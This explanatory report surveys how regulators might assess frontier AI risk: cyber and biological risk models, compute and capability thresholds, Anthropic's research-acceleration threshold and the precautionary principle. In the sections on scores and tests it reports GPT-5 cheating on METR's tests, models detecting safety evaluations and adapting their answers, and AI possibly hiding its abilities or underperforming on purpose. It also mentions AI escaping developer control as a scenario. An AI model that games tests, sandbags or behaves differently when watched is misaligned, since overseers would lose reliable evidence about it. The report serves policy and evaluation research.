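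The small-business scenario allowed a direct comparison of human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If their estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, the total would be about 37 times lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low, although nobody knows whether the humans were right.

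The humans disagreed most about quantities, especially for the hardest benchmark tasks. One estimated a factor at a third of its baseline, even though AI was supposed to increase it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Their combined distribution was so lopsided that the average damage lay above the 75th percentile. A regulator who planned for the average would therefore prepare for more damage than occurred in most of the simulated years. Planning for the median, however, would ignore the outcomes that contribute most of the expected damage.

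Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Criminals and victims publish little about failed attacks, so the baseline is uncertain. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. The experts gave ranges for average damage, and these probably understate the risk where rare attacks cause most of the harm.

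The indicators also go out of date quickly. The modellers chose the hacking benchmark Cybench partly because the best models still failed many of its tasks. By July 2026 the best score had reached about 93%, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) rejected it as an indicator. Once models can solve nearly every task, the score can no longer show how much more dangerous the next model is.

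### Computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, examines a rarer and more destructive kind of attack. Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, and the study covers those that destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. It says the main obstacle for attackers is finding an "elite exploit", a way of attacking widely used software that gives them extensive remote control and spreads without anyone clicking on anything.

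GovAI combined case studies and a risk model with a small pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and strong forecasters. Respondents estimated the risk from computer worms if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits. On that assumption, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

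These estimates do not include the chance that AI will give so many attackers this ability. If that chance were 10%, the expected increase would be a tenth as large. GovAI concludes that the estimates justify companies testing for the ability, but warns that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary. The experts also disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most, so even if they had agreed on the size of the danger, a regulator would not have known which measures to choose.

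### Turning expected harm into a limit

A regulator can compare a calculated risk with a risk threshold, which is a limit on harm itself. American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to less than one in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common limits for the leading AI companies, whose own thresholds are hard to compare. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this among ten kinds of attack and estimated how much each would grow if the public had access to an AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The estimated increases totaled $67.9 billion a year.

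They compared this with $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law, SB 53. To stay below it, a company would have to restrict access enough to cut the added harm to about 1.5% of what public access would cause. The harm is proportional to the starting estimate of cybercrime's cost, so that share would be about 7% if cybercrime cost $100 billion and 0.7% if it cost $1 trillion. The harm from public access exceeds the limit in every case, but whether access for vetted customers would be acceptable depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

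The $1 billion limit does not fit this calculation well. The law applies it to a single incident, whereas Anterola and colleagues add up a year of crimes, and 73% of the added harm comes from less skilled attacks such as phishing and common malware. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the limit only as a rough reference. An increase of $1 billion is also just 0.2% of the yearly total, which researchers know only to within a factor of ten. Almost any model that criminals found useful might therefore exceed the limit, and nobody could tell from crime statistics whether it had.

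The calculation also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. If better defences cancelled all the added harm from less skilled attacks, $18.25 billion would remain, still far above the limit. That result depends on the authors' own illustrative estimates, and they warn against using the figures to make release decisions. Their proposed trigger for stronger safeguards is a model's ability to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. They write that the justification for this trigger "does not depend on the dollar calculation". The calculation shows why such an attack matters and which release conditions deserve scrutiny.

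### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons and concluded that they could not justify a numerical estimate of the risk. Cybercrime is common enough for researchers to count attacks and estimate losses. For sophisticated biological attacks, the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero, there is no data on the chance of completing all the stages, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate probabilities, but nobody can check those estimates against past attacks.

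Tests of AI models cover only parts of the problem. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models scored about 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts. Anthropic's trials of more complete tasks gave less clear results. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.5's successor slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so the differences may be due to chance, and a model that recognises a test may not show everything it can do.

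Anterola and colleagues point out that AI helps most with the stages that depend on information, while others require materials and practical skill. Help with information can still raise the overall risk considerably, because the probabilities of success at each stage are multiplied together. Doubling any one of them doubles the total, however hard the other stages are. Help with planning matters less only if attackers were already likely to succeed at it. If AI raised their chance of planning well from 80% to 100%, the overall chance would rise by a quarter, but if it raised the chance of success at a practical stage from 1% to 5%, the overall chance would be five times as high. The evidence is weakest for the practical stages. Multiplying the probabilities also understates the risk if the calculation leaves out alternative ways of completing a stage.

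Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the limit they would set if the evidence existed. It would apply if, in at least 10% of simulations, the AI system's help at the stages that now hold attackers back multiplied the chance of a successful attack by more than a fixed factor, such as two. Experts would first have to estimate how much the system helps at each of those stages.

### Events missing from the list

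All these calculations start with a list of scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can complete that list for the most advanced AI, so regulators don't know some of the scenarios, as well as not knowing the probabilities. People who assess AI have nothing comparable to medicine's catalogue of harms, such as liver damage from drugs, which took more than a century of work on diagnosis and record-keeping to build.

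Risk analysts can overlook the missing events because they rely on experience. Carpenter and colleagues call this the "Lucretius problem", Nassim Taleb's term for the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened. The cyber models are open to the same criticism because Murray and colleagues favoured historically common scenarios. They accept that entirely new threats would need a different approach. A Bayesian network can include a "leak" term for ways of succeeding that the model omits, but they set it to zero for simplicity.

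Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy based on an exercise the US government already uses. Its terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on September 19, 2023. Nothing like this had happened before, but the scenario specified the time, place and wind direction precisely enough for insurers to work out which buildings and workers would be affected.

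For AI, one team would write similarly detailed disaster scenarios. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate how often each disaster would happen and what it would cost. An agency would publish the scenario and the updated total, and the teams would start again. Because the underwriters don't write the scenarios, they can more freely judge a frightening one to be very unlikely. A detailed scenario can also show where someone could have interrupted the disaster.

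The mathematics treats disasters as random events. If a disaster happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, it adds λξ to the expected yearly loss. If an analyst has a probability π of thinking of the disaster without the exercise, their estimate without it will be too low by (1 − π)λξ on average. For example, a $20 billion disaster that happens on average once in 200 years adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss. If the analyst has a 30% chance of thinking of it without the exercise, their estimate will be $70 million too low on average.

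This result assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If they thought the disaster ten times as likely as it is, they would add $1 billion a year, and their total would be further from the truth than if they had left the disaster out. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that anxious underwriters could cause an unjustified ban. Insurers are less likely to make this mistake in the Atlanta case, because they know a lot about bombs, contamination and the value of buildings. They would know much less about an AI system that had escaped its developer's control.

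The remedy adds scenarios to the list but does not answer the objection. Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Each new scenario moves from the third group to the second, but their estimate still covers only the first two. They admit that some scenarios may always remain outside the estimate, and that a hostile AI might deliberately choose an action nobody had prepared for.

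Scenario writers could at least measure how quickly they are running out of ideas. Suppose independent teams write 100 scenarios, and 30 describe a disaster that appears in no other scenario. A statistical rule that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's gives about a 30% chance that the next scenario will describe a disaster not yet on the list. If that figure fell to 2%, more scenarios would probably add little. But the rule covers only disasters that these writers are likely to imagine. Teams writing about the dangers of spray cans in 1960 could have run out of ideas without thinking of damage to the ozone layer.

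An incomplete list of possible disasters is more useful for refusing a release than for approving one. If the listed disasters alone account for more expected harm than the regulator will accept, adding others can only increase the total. If they fall below the limit, the missing ones might still push the total over it. This assumes that the estimates for the listed disasters are sound and that the regulator has also counted the ways the AI could prevent harm.

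### Correcting a model part by part

Like the forecasters who defend stating a probability, Murray and colleagues argue that explicit numbers let other people find and correct errors. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage does not change, somebody has to revise the model. One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve every task in the BountyBench benchmark, each criminal group will launch many more attacks that both encrypt and steal data. They expect security companies to notice the increase.

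Estimating each factor separately makes such corrections easier. If damage in the invented ransomware example turned out to be $40 million instead of $73 million, the modellers could not tell from the total alone which estimate was wrong. But if records showed about 9,750 attempts and a success rate of only 1.6%, they could keep their estimates of the number of groups and attempts and look for the mistake in their estimates for the stages of the attack. They can also work out beforehand which factor contributes most to the uncertainty and study that one first.

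The corrections may come too slowly, because attackers, defenders and AI models all change while researchers are collecting the data. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of AI ability. Also, if testers fail to bring out an AI's full abilities, or the AI hides them, every estimate based on its scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if the model included it.

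This defence of explicit models works best for common crimes such as ransomware, where researchers can compare a forecast with many attacks. For biological weapons, they can use controlled trials to check whether AI helps people with particular laboratory tasks. They cannot learn from these trials how many people would attempt an attack, and an error in that number changes the calculated risk as much as an error in the estimate of how much AI helps.

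## Can capability scores and compute stand in for risk?

Nobody can yet calculate the risk from most AI systems, so laws and company policies usually set limits on something developers can measure before anyone is harmed, such as the amount of computing used to train a model or the model's score on a test of hacking or virology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Computing totals and test scores measure neither, so they can stand in for risk only while they rise and fall with it.

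### The limits now in use

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion, or 10²⁵, operations.

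The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it gives the model's developer extra duties. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

Before training starts, developers know roughly how much compute they will use, and the many chips required would be hard to hide. But as methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. If a given ability needs only a third as much compute each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁵ model in two years with about 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU's limit. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses after training. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford,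 who estimates that AI companies use their own models with something like 10,000 times the compute that ordinary users have.

Capability thresholds are tied more directly to the danger. In their safety frameworks, AI companies describe abilities, such as giving an amateur real help in making a biological weapon, that would call for stronger safeguards. They then choose tests to check whether a model has those abilities.

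*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them, and rarely stated a maximum probability of harm.

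The grades partly reflect the graders' own views, since they worked at SaferAI, which wants companies to quantify risk. The graders also judged what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. Still, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and if the framework states no risk tolerance, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the company had accepted a risk that was not "acceptable". Outsiders also find it harder to notice when a company without a stated tolerance relaxes its standards.

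Some companies assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds given what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and other models. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is freely available. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. If ten companies release models in turn, and each model raises the yearly chance of an attack by 10% over the previous level, each company can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the chance will have risen 2.6-fold. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken everyone's standards over time.

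### A high score and a failed experiment

The best AI models score more than twice as high as human experts on a test of practical virology knowledge. If such scores tracked harm closely, a novice with one of these models should do much better in a laboratory than a novice without one.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices complete tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

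The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated their advantage on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. A regulator who wanted to refuse any model that doubled a novice's chances could not tell from this trial whether these models did.

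The trial's participants were also novices, and a trained biologist might make better use of the same advice. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, so the models it used were out of date before the results appeared in February 2026. Laboratory trials measure something much closer to harm than benchmarks, whose scores are only loosely connected to it. But trials are too slow to guide most decisions about releases, while a benchmark can score a new model within days.

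### Time horizons and real work

METR designed its time horizon to express test scores in human terms. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and estimated the task length at which each AI model succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes. The 80% horizon that LEAP's panelists forecast is stricter because it requires the model to succeed 80% of the time.

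Data from inside the companies give much shorter times. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on its own staff's use of AI agents in *Research acceleration* (2026), and Google has released some too. The writer Ramez Naam compared them with METR's measure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). For the same models, the METR-style 80% horizon was 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. For the best model on September 1 it was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That implies that agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

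Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, not from a METR measurement. But the conversion can't explain the whole gap, because in May METR reported an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, which is still about 15 times as long as 12 minutes.

Other differences could explain much of it. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most of its tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that its times are for people new to a project. If the companies' estimates are for experienced staff, who might do in 20 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours, that alone would produce a sixfold gap. Real assignments can also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% are, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

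The choice of success rate matters too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This is compatible with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes if success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. The 12-minute figure would matter more to a hospital, which needs reliable work, while the 46% would matter more to a criminal who can try again, since three independent attempts at that rate have an 84% chance of at least one success.

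A task counted as a success may also have involved human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a regulator assessing a particular danger needs a test of that danger.

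### What happens when people aim at the score

A measure tends to become less informative once people have a reason to influence it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model. Their true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and luck adds random error to their test scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the top-scoring version will score about 3.4 points above the mean, but only about 0.7 points of that will reflect real ability.

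A developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Choosing the lowest-scoring of the ten would make the model look 3.4 points less dangerous than average when the true difference is only 0.7 points. This can happen without cheating if the developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that found many cases of the model cheating in METR's tests. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. A regulator who saw only the final scores would have missed both findings.

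Harder and more realistic tests would help, but they are difficult to build quickly enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even METR's researchers find it increasingly hard to measure what new models can do.

### Models that recognise tests

Testers also need models to behave in tests as they would in ordinary use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI has noticed the same tendency in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

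Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it suspects it is being tested. If it suspects this in 96% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of them and underestimate the real rate by a factor of 25. They would need about 1,500 tests, instead of about 60, to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour once.

This is the worst case. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it and behave no differently. If it has the same suspicion during ordinary work, it may behave the same way there as in tests. So the 96% makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

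Testers can make their tests more realistic, because odd data or implausible tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested. They can also read a model's reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5. However, AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### A threshold met by expectation

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it "may imminently meet" one of its own thresholds, which covers AI dramatically accelerating research. Eight days later, it amended the filing again to say it had met the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, explains the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research,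 and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than, say, more computing power.

This was difficult to measure from the start. For its February risk report, Anthropic surveyed its staff about their use of AI, but METR (2026) thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poorly calibrated on such questions. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report described a factor above 2 as plausible.

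METR then got much deeper access. For eleven weeks its staff interviewed Anthropic's employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. Most of the estimates in this table come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the last one comes from Brinsa.

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
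| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in the August report | 1.97 times |

The estimates all show that progress has sped up, but not whether its pace has doubled. Treating the 95% interval as a probability distribution gives roughly a 40% to 50% chance that the true figure is above 2. Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution at 1.7 times, so the threshold is harder to reach if only that counts. Cotra thinks the rule applies to the whole acceleration, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

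Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since details of how one company speeds up its research could help others do the same. The public benchmarks are also incomplete. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the rate had not changed apart from one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included.

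In *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) reports that as of its November 2 filing, Anthropic was still evaluating the data and had not yet found that any current model exceeded the threshold. In its amended S-1 filing of November 10, the company declared the threshold met because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic had adopted a measurable threshold partly to avoid relying on predictions, but it relied on one when the measurements came out too close to the limit.

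In this case the prediction made the rule more cautious. If progress is accelerating, a company that waits until it has clearly observed a doubling may have little time left to prepare. But the same wording would let a less cautious company delay by predicting slower progress, and outsiders could not easily prove the forecast wrong. Regulators who adopt such a rule need to see the company's forecasts and check later whether they were right.

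### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

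Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. It is closely related to the logarithmic score for forecasts. Suppose a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is their geometric mean. Perplexity is 1 divided by this mean, or 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

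This measure has advantages over most benchmarks. Developers can calculate it automatically for any text, and models can't reach a maximum score by answering every question correctly, as they did on the hacking test Cybench. It also reflects improvements from better training methods, which training compute doesn't capture.

Four days later Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for success at tasks.

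The last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting text. Companies at the perplexity limit could keep improving their models this way, so the agreement might change their training methods more than it slows their progress.

The limit would also be fairly easy to game. If a developer halved the probability that a model gave to every plausible next word and spread the remainder over absurd ones, the model's perplexity would double. But the plausible words would keep their ranking, so a program that always chose the most likely word would write the same text. Inspectors could prevent this trick by running the model themselves. They would also have to use the same text for every company, because one model's perplexity on ordinary prose can't be compared with another's on computer code.

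### Using a proxy to decide where to look

These weaknesses matter less if regulators use a proxy to choose which models to examine. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, five of which are dangerous, and a compute limit flags 20, including four of the five. The limit works quite well as a trigger for closer scrutiny, because it cuts the number of models to examine by 90% and leads to only 16 unnecessary reviews. It is still a poor measure of risk, since 16 of the 20 models are harmless and banning them all would be a serious mistake.

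The EU's compute limit already works partly this way. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate a model below the limit if it has other reasons for concern.

Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research shows why the distinction is useful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because models should cross a warning threshold before the risk becomes high.

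The fifth dangerous model in the example is a bigger problem than the false alarms, since nobody will examine it. Regulators can reduce such misses by setting the limit low and by adding a second trigger that fails for different reasons. If compute and a capability test each caught 80% of dangerous models, and their misses were independent, examining every model that set off either one would catch 96%. Regulators would also have to revise both triggers regularly, as training becomes more efficient and models become too capable for the existing tests to measure.

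The review has to use better evidence than the score that triggered it, such as controlled trials, internal data and interviews with staff. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. At that rate, 20 reviews a year would need about 12 full-time inspectors, and reviewing all 200 models would need about 120.

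## Should regulators act before the evidence is in?

When a compute limit or capability test flags a model, inspectors may need months to review it, and the regulator has to decide whether the company may release it in the meantime. The biologists at Asilomar restricted their own experiments before anyone had shown that recombinant DNA did harm. The precautionary principle is the family of rules that permit or require such early action. Critics say it ignores the downsides of caution, and economists have tried to work out when it is better to wait for evidence.

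### Weak and strong precaution

The weak form of the precautionary principle says that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection from serious harm. Governments adopted a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which asks only for cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. AI companies have already taken this approach. Bengio and colleagues report that several released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A later laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices, so the safeguards may have been unnecessary, but companies can relax them if the evidence stays reassuring.

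The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes its most extreme version, which prohibits anything that might endanger public health or safety until its proponent proves it safe. Nobody could prove this about transformative AI, so the rule would ban it for the foreseeable future.

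The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation. Suppose a regulator refuses to release a model that finds software flaws. Criminals can't use it, but hospitals can't use it to fix their own systems either, and some may suffer attacks they could have prevented. The regulator therefore can't prove that refusing is safe. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, usually the ones easiest to picture. He still accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate.

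The EU's version of the precautionary principle avoids Sunstein's objection by weighing the downsides of regulating against those of not regulating. But this makes it much closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which requires probability estimates.

### When to plan for the worst

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a version that does without probabilities in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). It uses maximin in its simplest form, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi had pointed out that this rule would make someone in New York turn down a good job in Chicago if getting there required a flight, because the plane might crash. Gardiner, following John Rawls, therefore limits maximin to cases that meet three conditions:

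- people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes
- they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes.

He adds that the outcomes under consideration must be realistic. Harsanyi's example fails the first condition, because people know roughly how often planes crash.

AI meets the first condition fairly well if the critics of extinction forecasts are right. The second is much more doubtful, since someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about a drug that AI could help to discover. The cautious option must also avoid the unacceptable outcome. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would avoid it, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. If they are right, the worst outcome is the same with or without the restrictions, and maximin gives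 no reason to impose them.

Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, answered Sunstein more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires precautions to be proportional to the threat, which means they must be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule used to justify it does not also forbid it. It is efficient if it is the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

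A rule that prohibits anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe can't justify a ban on advanced AI, because the ban could conceivably cause one too, for example by delaying a vaccine in a severe pandemic. If the rule instead required a well-supported account of how the catastrophe would happen, it could still justify making companies protect their models from theft, since nobody has a comparable account of how better security would cause one.

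Steel's requirements keep the precautionary principle from contradicting itself, but people still have to agree on which accounts are well supported. Much of the disagreement between the two groups in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk was about this.

### Tiny probabilities and forgone benefits

Some scholars defend precaution by treating the extinction of all life as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. This argument could justify banning almost anything. It also can't rank the options if releasing a model and refusing to release it both carry some chance of extinction, because both then have an infinite expected loss. The regulator would have to ask which option makes extinction less likely. The answer is not obvious, because AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, as Winter and Bullock point out.

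Very large finite numbers cause a similar problem. If a government counts 10¹⁶ possible future people, a policy that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves 10 million lives in expectation. No one can measure a change that small, or even tell whether the policy would raise or lower the risk. Gardiner's and Steel's conditions would exclude most such cases. In 1960, they would also have excluded the danger from spray cans, which no one yet suspected.

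The median AI expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, so the case for precaution doesn't have to depend on tiny probabilities. But the size of a risk doesn't show how much a given policy would reduce it. Suppose a one-year delay would cause 100,000 deaths by postponing new medicines. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would still save lives in expectation if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. That is a small reduction, but a delay that merely moved the same research to another country might not achieve it.

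The benefits that regulation prevents are easy to neglect, because people seldom blame a regulator for a treatment that nobody invented. Winter and Bullock think regulation made nuclear power so expensive that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear energy could have prevented. They don't conclude that governments should leave dangerous technologies alone, and note that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons.

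### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can undervalue waiting when an action can't be undone. For example, a government can put off flooding a wild valley until next year, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it.

Suppose a company wants to publish a model's files, which nobody could recall afterwards. The model would bring $100 million of benefits a year for two years. It has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would also do $400 million of damage a year. The expected damage is $80 million a year, so publishing now is worth 2 × ($100 million − $80 million) = $40 million. A regulator who compared publishing now with a permanent refusal would approve publication.

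Now suppose tests will show within a year whether the model is dangerous. Waiting gives up the first year's benefits but leaves an 80% chance of safely earning $100 million in the second year, for an expected value of $80 million. The table shows how the comparison changes under other assumptions.

| Can the release be undone? | How the regulator learns of any danger | Release now | Wait a year |
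|---|---|---|---|
| No | Tests, within a year | $40 million | $80 million |
| No | Only after the second year | $40 million | $20 million |
| Yes | Tests, within a year | $100 million | $80 million |
| Yes | Only from a year of use | $100 million | $20 million |

The OECD calls the value of what people learn by delaying an irreversible decision "quasi-option value". Suppose a company must decide whether to release a model now or wait a year, and cannot withdraw the model once it is released. If waiting is worth $80 million with tests and $20 million without them, the quasi-option value is $60 million. If the evidence comes too late to affect the decision, waiting only loses a year of benefits. If the company can withdraw the model, releasing it immediately is better even if tests are coming, because the first year has a positive expected value and the company can stop if the results are bad.

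### When regulation is harder to undo

The same reasoning can favour delaying regulation. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) points out that environmental damage can be permanent, which is a reason to act early, but that money spent preventing it can be unrecoverable, which is a reason to wait.

Suppose a model already in use has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, an attack on the power grid will eventually do $400 million of damage unless electricity companies replace some equipment, which costs $60 million. Acting now costs $60 million whether or not the model is dangerous. If the regulator will learn the truth before any attack, it can wait and order the replacement only if necessary, at an expected cost of 20% × $60 million = $12 million. If the attack would come first, waiting has an expected cost of 20% × $400 million = $80 million.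 Waiting is therefore cheaper than acting now only if the evidence arrives before the harm.

The regulator may not know which will come first. Let *q* be the chance that, if the model is dangerous, the attack comes before the evidence. The expected cost of waiting, in millions of dollars, is:

0.2 × [400*q* + 60(1 − *q*)] = 12 + 68*q*

This exceeds $60 million if *q* is above about 71%. The regulator therefore needs estimates of both how quickly evidence will arrive and how dangerous the model is.

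More uncertainty can make it worth waiting longer when the government can't reverse its spending. In Pindyck's simplest model, estimates of a pollutant's future harm keep changing and never settle. If the harm has no upward trend, the interest rate is 4% and the estimates vary by about 20% a year, then by his formula the government should wait until the harm is twice as large as an ordinary cost-benefit test would require. If the damage is also irreversible, uncertainty can favour either acting or waiting.

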